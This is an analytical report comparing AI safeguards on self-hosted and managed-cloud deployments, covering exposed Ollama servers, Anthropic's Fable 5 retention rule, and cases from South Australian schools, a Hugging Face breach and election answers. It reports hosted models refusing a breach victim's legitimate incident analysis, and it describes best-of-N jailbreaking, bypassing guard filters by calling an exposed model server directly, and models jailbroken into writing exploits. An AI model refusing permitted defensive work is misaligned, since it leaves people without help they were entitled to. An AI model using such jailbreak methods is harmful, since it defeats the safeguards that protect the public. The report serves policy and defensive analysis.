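Security researchers can observe some self-run models from outside. Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own hardware, answers only requests from the same machine by default, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, which maps devices on the internet, scanned for Ollama servers over 293 days. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 publicly reachable servers in 130 countries. In its coverage of the results, The Hacker News (2026) put China's share at a little over 30%.

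The scans detected 36% of these servers only once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. Home internet connections often change address, so the total may count some machines more than once.

The scans revealed little about safeguards. At least 201 servers, about 0.1% of the total, had a standard system prompt that told the model to ignore its safety training. The true number may be higher because the researchers could read only some servers' prompts, and the scans don't show whether the other servers had working safeguards. Nearly half of the servers also advertised support for tool calls, so a stranger might be able to do more than generate text if the owner had connected the model to other programs.

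This kind of scan would also miss a filter in the program that normally calls the model. Suppose the bank ran gpt-oss-120b on one server and put its guard models in the chatbot's code. If an engineer accidentally opened the model server to the internet, strangers could bypass the guards by sending requests straight to the model. Customers would still have a filtered chatbot, but the scan would show only the open server.

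The study does not establish how many of the servers belonged to organisations. SentinelLABS classified them by type of network, and the results varied by method. By one method, 56% were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home broadband. By another, large cloud companies and telecom or residential networks each accounted for 32%. SentinelLABS could not classify between 16% and 19% of the servers. Network type also does not reliably show who owns a server, since a student can rent a cloud server and a small firm may use ordinary broadband.

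The scans also do not show what share of self-run models is exposed, because they miss organisations that left Ollama's default in place or put their server behind a firewall. The 175,108 servers are therefore a sample of less protected self-hosting, and comparing them with typical cloud customers would exaggerate the difference between the routes.

### What cloud accounts and public code reveal

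Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, can see inside its customers' cloud accounts. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Wiz studied anonymised settings from hundreds of thousands of cloud environments during 2025 and found managed AI services in 81% of them and self-hosted AI software in 90%. It also found that 63% of organisations hosted models themselves. Wiz describes the figures as lower-bound estimates and does not present them as a measure of global adoption.

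Wiz's *State of AI in the Cloud 2026* (2026) applies the 90% figure to "self-hosted models", but Wiz's *Key Takeaways from the 2026 State of AI in the Cloud Report* and SiliconANGLE apply it to self-hosted AI software. Such software could include programs that contain no model, so 63% is probably the better figure for models.

If the 81% and the 63% refer to the same population, at least 44% of organisations use both routes. The bank could easily be one of them, with a customer chatbot on Bedrock and a downloaded model in its fraud department. It would not fit either category in a survey that classified each organisation as "cloud" or "self-hosted".

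Many organisations may not have chosen to self-host. Among those that host models, 68% got at least some of them inside third-party software, and 18% got all of them that way. The bank might, for instance, buy a document-search program without realising that it contains a language model. Nobody at the bank would then think to add a filter, and the supplier might assume that the bank had added one. Wiz's summaries do not include the number of these models that had guardrails.

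Public code could in principle supply that figure. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues searched GitHub for Python files that mention a model, analysed the code to confirm that the program loads it, and found 167,959 such applications. Researchers could search the same code for calls to a guardrail library, but no study seems to have published such a count. The closest is *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026), which examined 157 popular open-source agent projects and describes them as a fixed sample rather than a census.

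A count of guardrail calls would also understate the use of safeguards on managed clouds. An application that relies on Foundry's default filter, or on a guardrail that a Bedrock administrator enforces, would look unprotected to someone reading its code. With downloaded weights, the deployer's own software usually has to call the filter, though the call may be in a separate program that researchers don't see.

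### What organisations report about themselves

The most useful survey for the bank covers a related industry, insurance. The *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) by EIOPA, the European Union's authority for insurance and occupational pensions, covers 347 insurers and similar firms in 25 countries. Nearly two-thirds of the firms already used generative AI, although most were still testing it. The share with a dedicated AI policy was 49%, up from a quarter in 2023. Insurers relied heavily on outside suppliers.

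*Generative AI EU Market Survey* (Mitton and Smith, 2026) summarises the controls that insurers described, including logs of prompts and outputs, checks for consistent answers, and human review. About 64% of the uses were internal, where an employee can often catch a mistake before it reaches a customer. A filter may seem less urgent there than in a public chatbot.

EIOPA doesn't sell guardrails, which makes its survey more credible than most. But insurers may want to look careful to a supervisor. Having a policy also doesn't guarantee that a filter is in place. A bank's policy might require an output check on every chatbot, while the team that built the chatbot has never read the policy.

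Surveys by companies that sell security products need more caution, because a worrying result helps their sales. *OpenText study warns of AI security & governance gap* (Salmon, 2026) covers one that the software company OpenText published with the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. The 1,878 respondents worked in IT or IT security, and 52% of enterprises had at least partly deployed generative AI. Data Centre Solutions adds that 43% had a risk-based strategy for managing AI and 41% had privacy policies specific to AI. In the same survey, 62% reported difficulty reducing model and bias risks. That figure could include both teams whose filters block too many harmless questions and teams that have never installed a filter.

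Questions about obstacles are just as broad. PwC (2025), which sells advice on AI governance, asked 310 US business leaders to choose up to three barriers to "operationalizing responsible AI and AI governance practices". The options included a lack of tools, a limited budget and unclear ownership. Each could explain why an organisation has no filter, but a respondent might have been thinking of staff training or an ethics committee. According to GRC Report's *EIOPA Survey Highlights Rapid but Measured Generative AI Adoption*, insurers in EIOPA's survey named privacy and security, legal compliance and a shortage of skilled staff, but as obstacles to using generative AI at all rather than to adding safeguards.

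A better survey would ask about one application at a time, and could cover which company runs the model, whether a separate filter checks the answers, and what happens when the filter fails. Some answers would still be wrong. A Foundry customer might report having no filter because nobody had set one up, even though Microsoft's default was running. Someone using Bedrock might report having a filter because the company's account contains a guardrail, even though the chatbot's code doesn't specify it.

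### Does the route or the organisation make the difference?

If such a survey did find more filters among cloud customers, the cloud might have made filters easier to add, or the organisations that choose clouds might have added them anyway. Researchers call the second possibility a selection effect.

An example shows how large the effect could be. In a hypothetical group of 500 regulated and 500 unregulated firms, 80% of the regulated firms and 30% of the unregulated ones use a filter, whichever route they take. In the same group, 80% of the regulated firms and 40% of the unregulated ones choose a managed cloud.

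| | Managed cloud | Self-run model |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated firms | 400, of which 320 use a filter | 100, of which 80 use a filter |
| Unregulated firms | 200, of which 60 use a filter | 300, of which 90 use a filter |
| All firms | 380 of 600 use a filter (63%) | 170 of 400 use a filter (43%) |

In the example, the share of firms using filters is about 21 percentage points higher among cloud customers, even though the way a firm gets its model has no effect on whether it uses them. A government that relied on the raw figures might urge companies to move to the cloud and find that the number of filters did not change.

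Real organisations differ by sector and size in ways that could produce this pattern. EY found that 74% of organisations in one group of sectors had a committee to oversee their responsible-AI principles, compared with 61% in other industries. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 22% from smaller companies. In a survey by Foundry, a technology publisher unrelated to Microsoft's service of that name, 82% of buyers at larger companies said they understood their cloud provider's plans for AI, compared with 69% at smaller ones. Larger companies may therefore be better placed both to use a cloud's filters and to build their own.

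The evidence is less clear on which route the more careful organisations prefer. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that the three largest cloud providers served more than 80% of the financial firms it surveyed. This fits the idea that regulated firms favour clouds, but the survey has no comparison group of unregulated firms. It also covers cloud services in general, so the figure could include banks that run downloaded weights on rented cloud servers. Some banks may run their own models because they are strict about customer data. If so, this selection effect would make self-hosting look safer than it is.

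None of these studies separates the effect of the route from the effect of the organisation that chose it. However, customers can't freely turn off Foundry's harm filter for OpenAI's text models, so almost all of them must have it because of the route, whatever kind of organisation they are. But Microsoft supplied that filter, so its presence doesn't show that customers on this route do more for themselves.

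Researchers could learn more by studying organisations that use both routes. For example, comparing a bank's cloud chatbot with a similar one it runs itself would hold the bank's size, regulator and general caution constant. The two applications would need to serve similar purposes, since a public chatbot needs more filtering than an internal search tool.

AWS could also compare the share of Bedrock calls that passed through a guardrail before and after organisation-wide enforcement became available in April 2026, and publish the result without revealing any customer's prompts. Microsoft and Google could produce similar figures for the filters that customers have to switch on. No company could do this for downloaded weights, so a fair comparison would require self-hosting organisations to let researchers inspect their systems. The most careful organisations would probably agree first, which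 could skew the sample.

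## How developers' safety conditions follow models onto clouds

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required every platform offering the model to store business customers' prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. Amazon Bedrock enforced this by blocking calls from customers whose settings forbade storage. Three days after the release, Anthropic withdrew the model from every platform at once. A developer can therefore keep some control over a model that a cloud company runs. But customers disliked the storage rule, and by September AWS and Anthropic had changed who could read the data and promised to change who held it.

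### Why Anthropic wanted the traffic

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but only approved partners can use Mythos 5. Fable 5 is generally available, and its classifiers pass some requests about subjects such as hacking and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic classes both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that its policies for such models apply wherever customers can get them, including on other companies' clouds.

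Some misuse becomes visible only over many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request and hopes that one works. If each variation has a 1 in 300 chance of getting past the classifiers, an attacker who sends 300 of them has about a 63% chance of at least one success. A single blocked request looks like a false alarm, so the operator has to compare the near-copies from the same account to recognise the attack. It can't do that if it deletes each request after answering.

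Stolen credentials pose a similar problem. If a thief used the bank's access key to write malware, every request would appear to come from a trusted customer, and a change in the pattern of requests might be the only sign of the theft.

The rule affected organisations that had arranged zero data retention, either directly with Anthropic or through a cloud. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, it overrode those agreements. These organisations could still use older Claude models on the old terms. The rule changed nothing for people on Anthropic's consumer plans, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

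### How Bedrock enforces the condition

Bedrock has a setting called the data retention mode, with which a customer states how much storage and review it will accept. The modes run from strict to permissive:

| Mode | What the customer permits |
|---|---|
| none | No storage of prompts or answers |
| default | Storage by AWS, if the model's own policy requires it |
| aws_review | Storage by AWS, and reading by AWS staff |
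| provider_data_share | At first, sharing with the model's developer; now the same as aws_review in practice |

Each model has a list of allowed modes, and Bedrock checks the customer's mode against that list before running the model. According to AWS's *Data retention*, as of late November 2026 the list for Fable 5.2 contains only the two most permissive modes. If the bank's mode were "none" or "default", its call to Fable would return an error. The list for Opus 4.8 contains all four modes, so the bank could call that model with any mode and AWS would store nothing.

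The customer can choose a mode for a single project or for a whole account, and Bedrock uses the project's mode if there is one. If neither has a mode, Bedrock uses the model's default, which isn't enough for Fable. Someone at the bank therefore has to opt in before anyone there can use Fable.

If the bank wants to opt in for one research project and keep "none" everywhere else, it must use the bedrock-mantle address, because bedrock-runtime doesn't have projects. But guardrails work only on bedrock-runtime. A team that wanted guardrails as well would have to change the mode for its whole account, use a separate account for Fable, or stay on bedrock-mantle and check its text through AWS's separate guardrail call.

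Changing the mode for a whole account does not make AWS start storing the bank's Opus 4.8 traffic, but it does let staff call any other model that requires storage. An administrator can prevent this with an organisation-wide policy that forbids every mode except "none", or one that allows storage but not human review. Under either policy, nobody at the bank could opt in to Fable.

The mode also applies to one region at a time. On 1 July the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod called Fable 5 successfully through a US region, but a call from Tokyo failed because the mode there was "default". In *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), Classmethod says it could not identify the cause. The most likely explanation is that its engineers had opted in for the US region only.

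### Launch and conflicting accounts of custody

Fable 5 reached Bedrock on 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released it. At launch, the only allowed mode was provider_data_share. In its launch post, AWS said that Anthropic required 30 days' storage and human review, and warned customers who opted in that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". In mid-June, AWS's *Data retention* also stated that AWS shared prompts and answers with Anthropic.

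However, in a shorter notice on launch day, AWS (2026) promised that Bedrock "keeps your data within AWS infrastructure". Anthropic also says on its retention help page that data stored through Bedrock stays in AWS.

The security research firm Securosis noticed the conflict in the week of the launch and suggested that both accounts could be true, because AWS might hold the files while Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read them there. It added that neither company had given a clear written answer. A bank's data protection officer would have had to describe the arrangement to a regulator without knowing which account was right.

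### The withdrawal of 12 June

On 12 June, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they connected, so it disabled both models for everyone. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reports that AWS updated its launch post the same day to say that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users.

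The withdrawal also affected companies that had built Fable into their own products. GitHub (2026) suspended the model in its Copilot coding assistant on 12 June, after offering it for three days, and kept the other Claude models available.

The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, whose cloud division was selling the model. They had used prompts to get round Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor finding, because less capable models, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic was testing its own product, but outsiders could repeat the comparison with Kimi K2.7.

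Anthropic used the episode to defend the storage rule in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It argued that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so developers also need monitoring that catches successful ones quickly.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored its own services the next day. Anthropic promised that access through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft would follow "as quickly as possible". Classmethod made a successful call on Bedrock on the afternoon of 1 July, Japan time, so access there returned within hours.

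Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic, but also flags more harmless coding requests. Developers can make such a change for all their hosted customers at once. The bank would get the better protection without doing anything, but its programmers would also have more harmless requests flagged.

### Review moves to AWS

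During the summer, AWS stopped offering provider_data_share, the Bedrock mode that shares customers' data with Anthropic. Bedrock still required this mode on 5 July, according to Classmethod's *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock* (2026). By the start of September, when Fable 5.1 came out, AWS was telling customers to use aws_review instead. In this mode, AWS stores the traffic and its own staff do the human review, and Anthropic receives none of the traffic. Customers who had already chosen provider_data_share did not have to change anything.

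Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, has the same requirement. So Anthropic still decides that traffic on Bedrock must be stored and reviewed, but AWS does the storing and reviewing.

The two companies' pages still differ on the storage period. Anthropic gives it as at least 30 days, with longer storage for safety investigations, while AWS gives it as up to 30 days. AWS's own pages also differ on how much its staff may read. Its abuse detection page allows human review of traffic that a classifier has flagged, while its retention page allows review of any request to Fable. The bank should ask AWS to settle both points in writing before it sends customers' questions to the model.

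Anthropic also has less information under the new arrangement. An attacker who split a campaign between Bedrock and Anthropic's own service would leave some of the evidence with each company. AWS does not explain on its pages what its reviewers tell Anthropic when they confirm misuse.

### What customers objected to

The first objection was about confidentiality. Before June, model developers never saw Bedrock customers' prompts, and InfoQ writes that Bedrock had passed many companies' legal and security reviews because of this guarantee. Securosis called Bedrock's neutrality "the product" and accused AWS of giving it up. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would expose the puzzles. Reuters, citing The Verge, reported on 10 June that Microsoft, which sells access to Fable 5, was limiting its own employees'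 use of the model while its lawyers studied the rule. Microsoft was worried about customer data and confidential information.

US law generally requires health organisations to have a contract, known as a business associate agreement, with any company that handles patient records for them. One commenter quoted by InfoQ had such an agreement with AWS but not with Anthropic, so could not legally send patient data to Fable 5. The move to review by AWS should help, though a hospital would still want to confirm that its agreement covers AWS staff reading the records.

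European customers objected that Anthropic would become another company processing their data, which meant amending contracts and records. Securosis also pointed to the CLOUD Act, under which US authorities can demand data that US companies store abroad. This risk already existed because AWS is a US company, but zero retention had left almost nothing to demand, and now there were 30 days of conversations. The storage location depends on where AWS processes the request, so if the bank used Bedrock's global routing from Frankfurt, its customers' questions could be stored outside Europe.

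Security teams complained that they had no warning. The retention setting went live with the model and had no page in AWS's web console. According to Securosis, anyone with a suitable access key could change it for a whole account. AWS recorded the change under a different name from other Bedrock events, so existing alarms might miss it. When the launch post went out, the documentation did not yet include the policy that would have let administrators block the change. AWS could have avoided these problems by publishing the controls a few weeks earlier.

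Much of this evidence comes from one security firm and from comments on social media, so it doesn't show how many customers stayed away. But Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that many companies, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that came with data retention.

### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic's first answer was that it makes limited use of the data. It doesn't train models on the stored conversations, and by default its staff can't read them. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can look at it, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter.

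Its second answer, announced at the beginning of September, was a programme called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Anthropic designed it with more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks. EFS keeps the 30 days of monitoring but changes who holds the data and who reads it:

- The customer can store the traffic in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys.
- Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of that traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as cyberattacks or stolen credentials.
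- Any warning goes to the customer, whose own staff investigate it. No Anthropic employee has to read anything.

Anthropic charges nothing for this, but the customer pays its cloud provider for the storage. At 1,000 short questions an hour, storage would cost the bank very little. The bank would also need trained people to investigate the warnings, and they would probably cost far more.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes the best criticism of the design. Software has to unlock and read data to scan it, wherever the data is stored, so a promise that Anthropic's employees can't see the data doesn't mean that its systems can't. The article also notes that Anthropic has published few technical details and no independent audit. Another difficulty is that a dishonest customer could ignore warnings about its own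 hacking. Anthropic keeps its live classifiers and its power to enforce its usage policy for such cases, but it has not explained how it would learn of misuse that only the stored traffic reveals.

### Has the programme started?

EFS was not yet generally available in late November 2026. On 24 November, Anthropic's page on Covered Models still described the rollout as upcoming, "in phases beginning in Fall 2026". Anthropic's *Release notes* list no launch up to 12 November, and AWS describes customer-held storage and keys as planned. However, the request form, Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, describes the rollout in the present tense, so a few customers may already have EFS. Filling in the form does not guarantee access.

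The temporary substitute for eligible customers is zero data retention on the Fable models. Everyone else is still subject to the 30-day rule, so the title of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* is misleading.

The substitute covers only internal business applications, so an assistant for the bank's own analysts might qualify, but the public chatbot would not. AWS gives 31 December 2026 as the substitute's last day for Fable 5 and 5.1. After that, AWS will again store all traffic for up to 30 days. A bank that relies on the exemption should decide before then whether its analysts can keep using the model if EFS is late.

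Anthropic considers stored traffic necessary for detecting the most sophisticated misuse, yet it has exempted selected companies from having their traffic stored for months. That is reasonable if those companies are unlikely to attack anyone, but without those records, a thief with one of their access keys would be harder to catch.

### Two hosting options on Foundry

Microsoft Foundry has two hosting options for Claude, "Hosted on Azure" and "Hosted on Anthropic". Under the second, Claude runs on Anthropic's own infrastructure. Anthropic operates the model under both options. Many Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models are available under both, and a customer who accepts the default settings for one of these gets the Azure version. The Fable and Mythos models are available only under "Hosted on Anthropic".

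Sources have also differed on where flagged content is stored. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* took Microsoft's documentation to mean that flagged content could leave Azure for review by Anthropic, even with the Azure option. Anthropic says that content flagged for its review stays in Azure storage, and that its own systems receive only data without prompts or answers, such as classifier scores and billing records. In both accounts, Anthropic's staff may read the flagged text.

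InfoQ quotes a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, does not allow Anthropic's models through Foundry for this reason. Customers can restrict processing to the United States but not to Europe. Microsoft operates OpenAI's models itself and offers European processing for them, so European companies find them easier to approve.

Custody of the same model therefore differs by platform. The table gives the standard terms for Fable 5.2, without EFS or an exemption.

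| Platform | Who operates the model | Who holds the stored traffic | Who may read flagged traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS staff |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's approved reviewers |
| Google's Agent Platform | Google | Google Cloud | Not specified by Anthropic |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Apparently Anthropic | Anthropic's approved reviewers |

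Bedrock would be the clearest choice for a bank that wanted to use Fable without Anthropic handling its customers' questions. In June, however, according to AWS's description, Bedrock would have been no better in this respect than going to Anthropic directly.

On Foundry, retention applies to a whole Azure subscription, so a customer with zero retention who wants to use Fable has to create a separate subscription for the Covered Models.

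### OpenAI's conditions on Bedrock

OpenAI attaches lighter conditions to its models on Bedrock. AWS stores only traffic that a classifier flags, for up to 30 days, and automated systems analyse it for abuse. Eligible customers can ask AWS for zero retention. In September, Amazon (2026) advertised that customers can use GPT-6 Astra without sharing data with OpenAI, which seems to be a reference to Fable's launch.

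At 1,000 questions an hour, the bank's chatbot would handle 720,000 in 30 days. AWS would store all of them if the chatbot ran on Fable, but only 7,200 if it ran on an OpenAI model and the classifier flagged 1% of questions.

Storing only flagged traffic protects privacy better but catches less misuse. It would probably still work against best-of-N jailbreaking, because the classifier would flag many failed attempts. It would work less well against someone who splits a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces, because AWS would not keep the pieces the classifier let through.

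OpenAI acknowledges this gap. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), it committed to zero retention for its most advanced models but said that the safety systems compatible with this policy judged each interaction separately. It previewed a system called Private Safety Processing to look for patterns across interactions. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the system would send OpenAI only a narrow safety signal. In August OpenAI was still testing it with early customers. If both companies deliver what they have promised, their approaches will be much alike, with software scanning data that the developer's staff can't read.

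OpenAI relies on vetting for its most sensitive models. Two of its cybersecurity offerings reached Bedrock on 11 August. Daybreak Red gives access to a model trained for cybersecurity, and Daybreak Blue to a general model with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. Both are open only to eligible customers, who enrol through OpenAI or their AWS account team. Amazon does not specify in its announcement which company decides who is eligible, but it promises that nobody can access customers' prompts or outputs. OpenAI therefore has to judge customers mainly by who they are, before they start using the models. Anthropic also vets customers for its Mythos models, but it requires data retention as well.

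AWS exempts OpenAI's open-weight models, gpt-oss and gpt-oss-safeguard, from the storage of flagged traffic. The exemption makes sense because anyone who wanted to misuse gpt-oss-120b could avoid monitoring on Bedrock by downloading the model.

### Why the same conditions fail for downloaded weights

Anthropic's storage rule works because customers' requests pass through a machine that an operator controls. The developer of an open-weight model could write the same 30-day rule into its licence, but a deployer who ignored it could still use the model, and the developer would be unlikely to find out.

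The June withdrawal depended on the same thing. Anthropic asked a few operators to switch the model off, and they did so within hours. A similar order to Moonshot about Kimi K2.7, which could find the same vulnerabilities, would not have affected copies that people had already downloaded.

Withdrawal is also a risk for customers who have done nothing wrong. Fable 5 was unavailable for almost three weeks because of a finding that Anthropic considered minor. A bank whose chatbot depended on the model would have had to switch to Opus 4.8 or another model that evening and repeat its safety tests afterwards. The bank could have run gpt-oss-120b on its own servers throughout, but that model is weaker and would have had no outside monitoring.

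## Cases where the route helped or hindered an organisation

South Australia's education department says a ready-made Microsoft filter helped it put a chatbot into schools quickly. In July 2026, hosted models refused to analyse the evidence of a break-in for Hugging Face, which had to run an open-weight model instead. Two other cases are less clear. Anthropic and a non-profit disagreed over whether Claude's poor answers about voting were due to its developer interface, and Microsoft and AWS took different precautions when they listed controversial models.

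### A school chatbot behind Microsoft's filter

The Premier of South Australia (2023) announced in July a trial of EdChat, a chatbot built with Microsoft for state schools. Microsoft's filtering service, Azure AI Content Safety, checked students' questions and the chatbot's answers. In Microsoft's *How Azure AI Content Safety helps protect users*, Simon Chapman, the state education department's director of digital architecture, calls the service "a must-have" and says the department could not have moved so fast without it. When Microsoft published this, nearly 1,500 students and 150 teachers at eight secondary schools had tried EdChat, and the department was still evaluating the results.

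Microsoft published this account on the day it put the filter on general sale as a separate product, so it had a strong incentive to pick a satisfied customer. Chapman knows what held his department back, and his claim about speed is believable. But he compares EdChat with public chatbots, which he says have no guardrails for students, rather than comparing Microsoft's filter with another company's or with a guard model the department could have run itself.

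The same article also weakens the case for the cloud route itself. The filter is a separate product that can also check text from open-source models and other companies' models. The energy company Shell used it this way on an internal platform where staff build applications with open-source and other models. South Australia could therefore have downloaded a model and still bought Microsoft's filter. The department probably saved time more because the filter was already built than because the model was rented.

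The department later commissioned an outside review from Telstra-Quantium, a data analytics company, and The Learning Future, an education consultancy. The review covered 9,766 students and 1,414 educators at the pilot schools between July 2023 and June 2024, according to the appendices published by the South Australia Department for Education. Everingham reports in *AI-driven EdChat goes statewide in SA schools* that more than 40% of students and 36% of educators used the tool at least once. The reviewers found that 94% of students' interactions related to school subjects.

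That is good news for teachers, but it is weak evidence about the filter, because the review concentrated on uptake and usage. The other 6% of interactions could have been harmful requests or harmless questions about football. A filter can also block questions about schoolwork. Students used EdChat to research *Of Mice and Men*, which ends with a shooting, and a strict violence filter might block a reasonable question about the last chapter. To judge the filter, the department would need to count the harmful messages it let through and the ordinary ones it blocked.

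The South Australia Department for Education's *AI tool to roll out to all public high schools* (2025) announced in September that every public secondary student would get EdChat from the following term. The department has also opened it to its nearly 42,000 staff. It probably would not have expanded access after a serious failure in the pilot schools. But the department points out that South Australia was the only Australian jurisdiction not to ban AI in schools, so its government also had a political reason to want the project to succeed.

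### Hosted models that refused a victim's evidence

According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), the attack on Hugging Face ran from 9 to 13 July 2026. An automated agent got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's security team wanted to use an AI model to analyse the agent's log of more than 17,000 actions.

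The team first tried leading models through commercial APIs. A model has to read an attack to analyse it, so the team submitted real hacking commands and malicious code. The providers blocked these requests because their safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The team used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials that the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys, which took hours instead of the usual days.

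It is unclear how much the refusals hindered Hugging Face, because its disclosure gave no figure for the time lost. In a later report, quoted by Forlini, the company identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and wrote that they "refused a large part of that work", so they presumably did the rest. Buying the same models through Bedrock would probably not have helped, because a model keeps its trained refusals on every hosted route.

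Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it gains when they look useful, but its disclosure is milder than much of the commentary. The company recommends that defenders have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure before an incident, and adds that this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further, arguing that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission" (*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, Forlini, 2026). David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, concluded that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle.

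Sacks's conclusion needs more evidence than this case provides. The case shows what happens when a classifier blocks a defender, but nobody has published a comparable account of the attackers whom the same classifiers stopped that week. Anyone deciding whether to loosen the classifiers has to weigh both effects.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own closed models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking ability. For the test, it had reduced the models' refusals and left out its usual classifiers. Hugging Face, the victim, had faced another developer's safeguards at full strength. OpenAI (2026) also announced, a week after the intrusion had ended, that it had brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme for vetted defenders and was helping the company use OpenAI's models to improve its defences.

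Anthropic had explained its approach before the attack. When it restored Fable on 30 June, it wrote, in a passage The Stack quoted, that it had deliberately set the classifiers to trigger on some requests "that we know are likely benign". A request had to look very clearly safe to get through, so the classifiers would block a log full of working attack commands.

Anthropic also had a procedure for exceptions. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, about new settings in a common programming tool and getting a block message with a link to a form for Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Customers can use the program to ask for an adjustment based on how they use Claude. This exchange took place in April, three months before the attack.

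Vetted access of this kind might have prevented many of the refusals if Hugging Face had arranged it in advance. Neither its disclosure nor Forlini's two articles mention an application. If Hugging Face had applied during the attack, which lasted about five days, approval might not have come in time. Hugging Face also reports that running its own model kept the attacker's data and the credentials in the log on its own systems, which vetted access would not have done. Under the retention rule for Fable, they could have been stored outside the company for 30 days.

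OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* attributes the problem to the provider's inability to check who was asking or where the logs had come from. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops technology for controlling shared data, wants such requests to include verifiable proof of both, so that a provider could grant a narrow exception. It is promoting its own method, but its diagnosis seems right. However, the proof would have to remain reliable after a break-in. This intruder had already harvested credentials from Hugging Face, and a system that relied on those credentials could have mistaken the intruder for the security team.

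The bank's security team could apply for vetted access now, or test an open-weight model on old attack logs. Either would take far longer during an emergency. Hugging Face already had the hardware and staff to run an open-weight model, which few victims of a break-in would have.

### Voting answers through two interfaces

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the consultancy Dewey Digital to put voters' questions to seven AI products. The questions came word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and concerned 63 close races. The consultancy had collected 151,872 answers by late October, according to *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026).

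In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three voting questions, Microsoft's Copilot to one in four, and ChatGPT to one in ten.

*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, 2026) reported that Anthropic, responding to a non-profit's test, said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The non-profit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface. Microsoft did not blame the route, and said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

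Anthropic and the non-profit could both be right, since the developer interface may lack the safeguards and the safeguards may make little difference to the accuracy of the answers. Gardner does not separate the results for the two interfaces in the October summary, so readers cannot check how close the "comparable" results were. The summary also shows that language mattered, as 32% of the responses to voting questions in Spanish were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

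A content filter that screens for material such as hate or violence would not catch a wrong voter registration deadline. An up-to-date web search or a link to the election office would help more. A chatbot's website may provide these automatically, but a program that calls the model through an API may have them only if the program's developer has added them.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) notes that people ask Claude when, where and how to vote, and describes the company's work on making the answers accurate and impartial. By Anthropic's own account, some of this work may not cover a voter guide that a local newspaper built on the API, though the newspaper might reasonably have assumed that all of it did. The newspaper would need to find out which protections are part of the model rather than Claude's website.

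In January 2024, about 50 election officials, researchers, journalists and others tested five models through developers' interfaces, and half of the answers were rated inaccurate. They acknowledged in a Las Vegas Sun article that these interfaces don't always give the same answers as the chatbots' websites. Testers could measure the difference by asking both the same questions on the same day.

The bank could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If its managers approved the project after trying Claude on the website and liking its cautious answers about savings, they would have tested a different product from the one their customers would use.

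### DeepSeek and Grok on other companies' clouds

A cloud company that lists an outside model can change the model, put a filter in front of it, or only advise customers to add one. All three happened with R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

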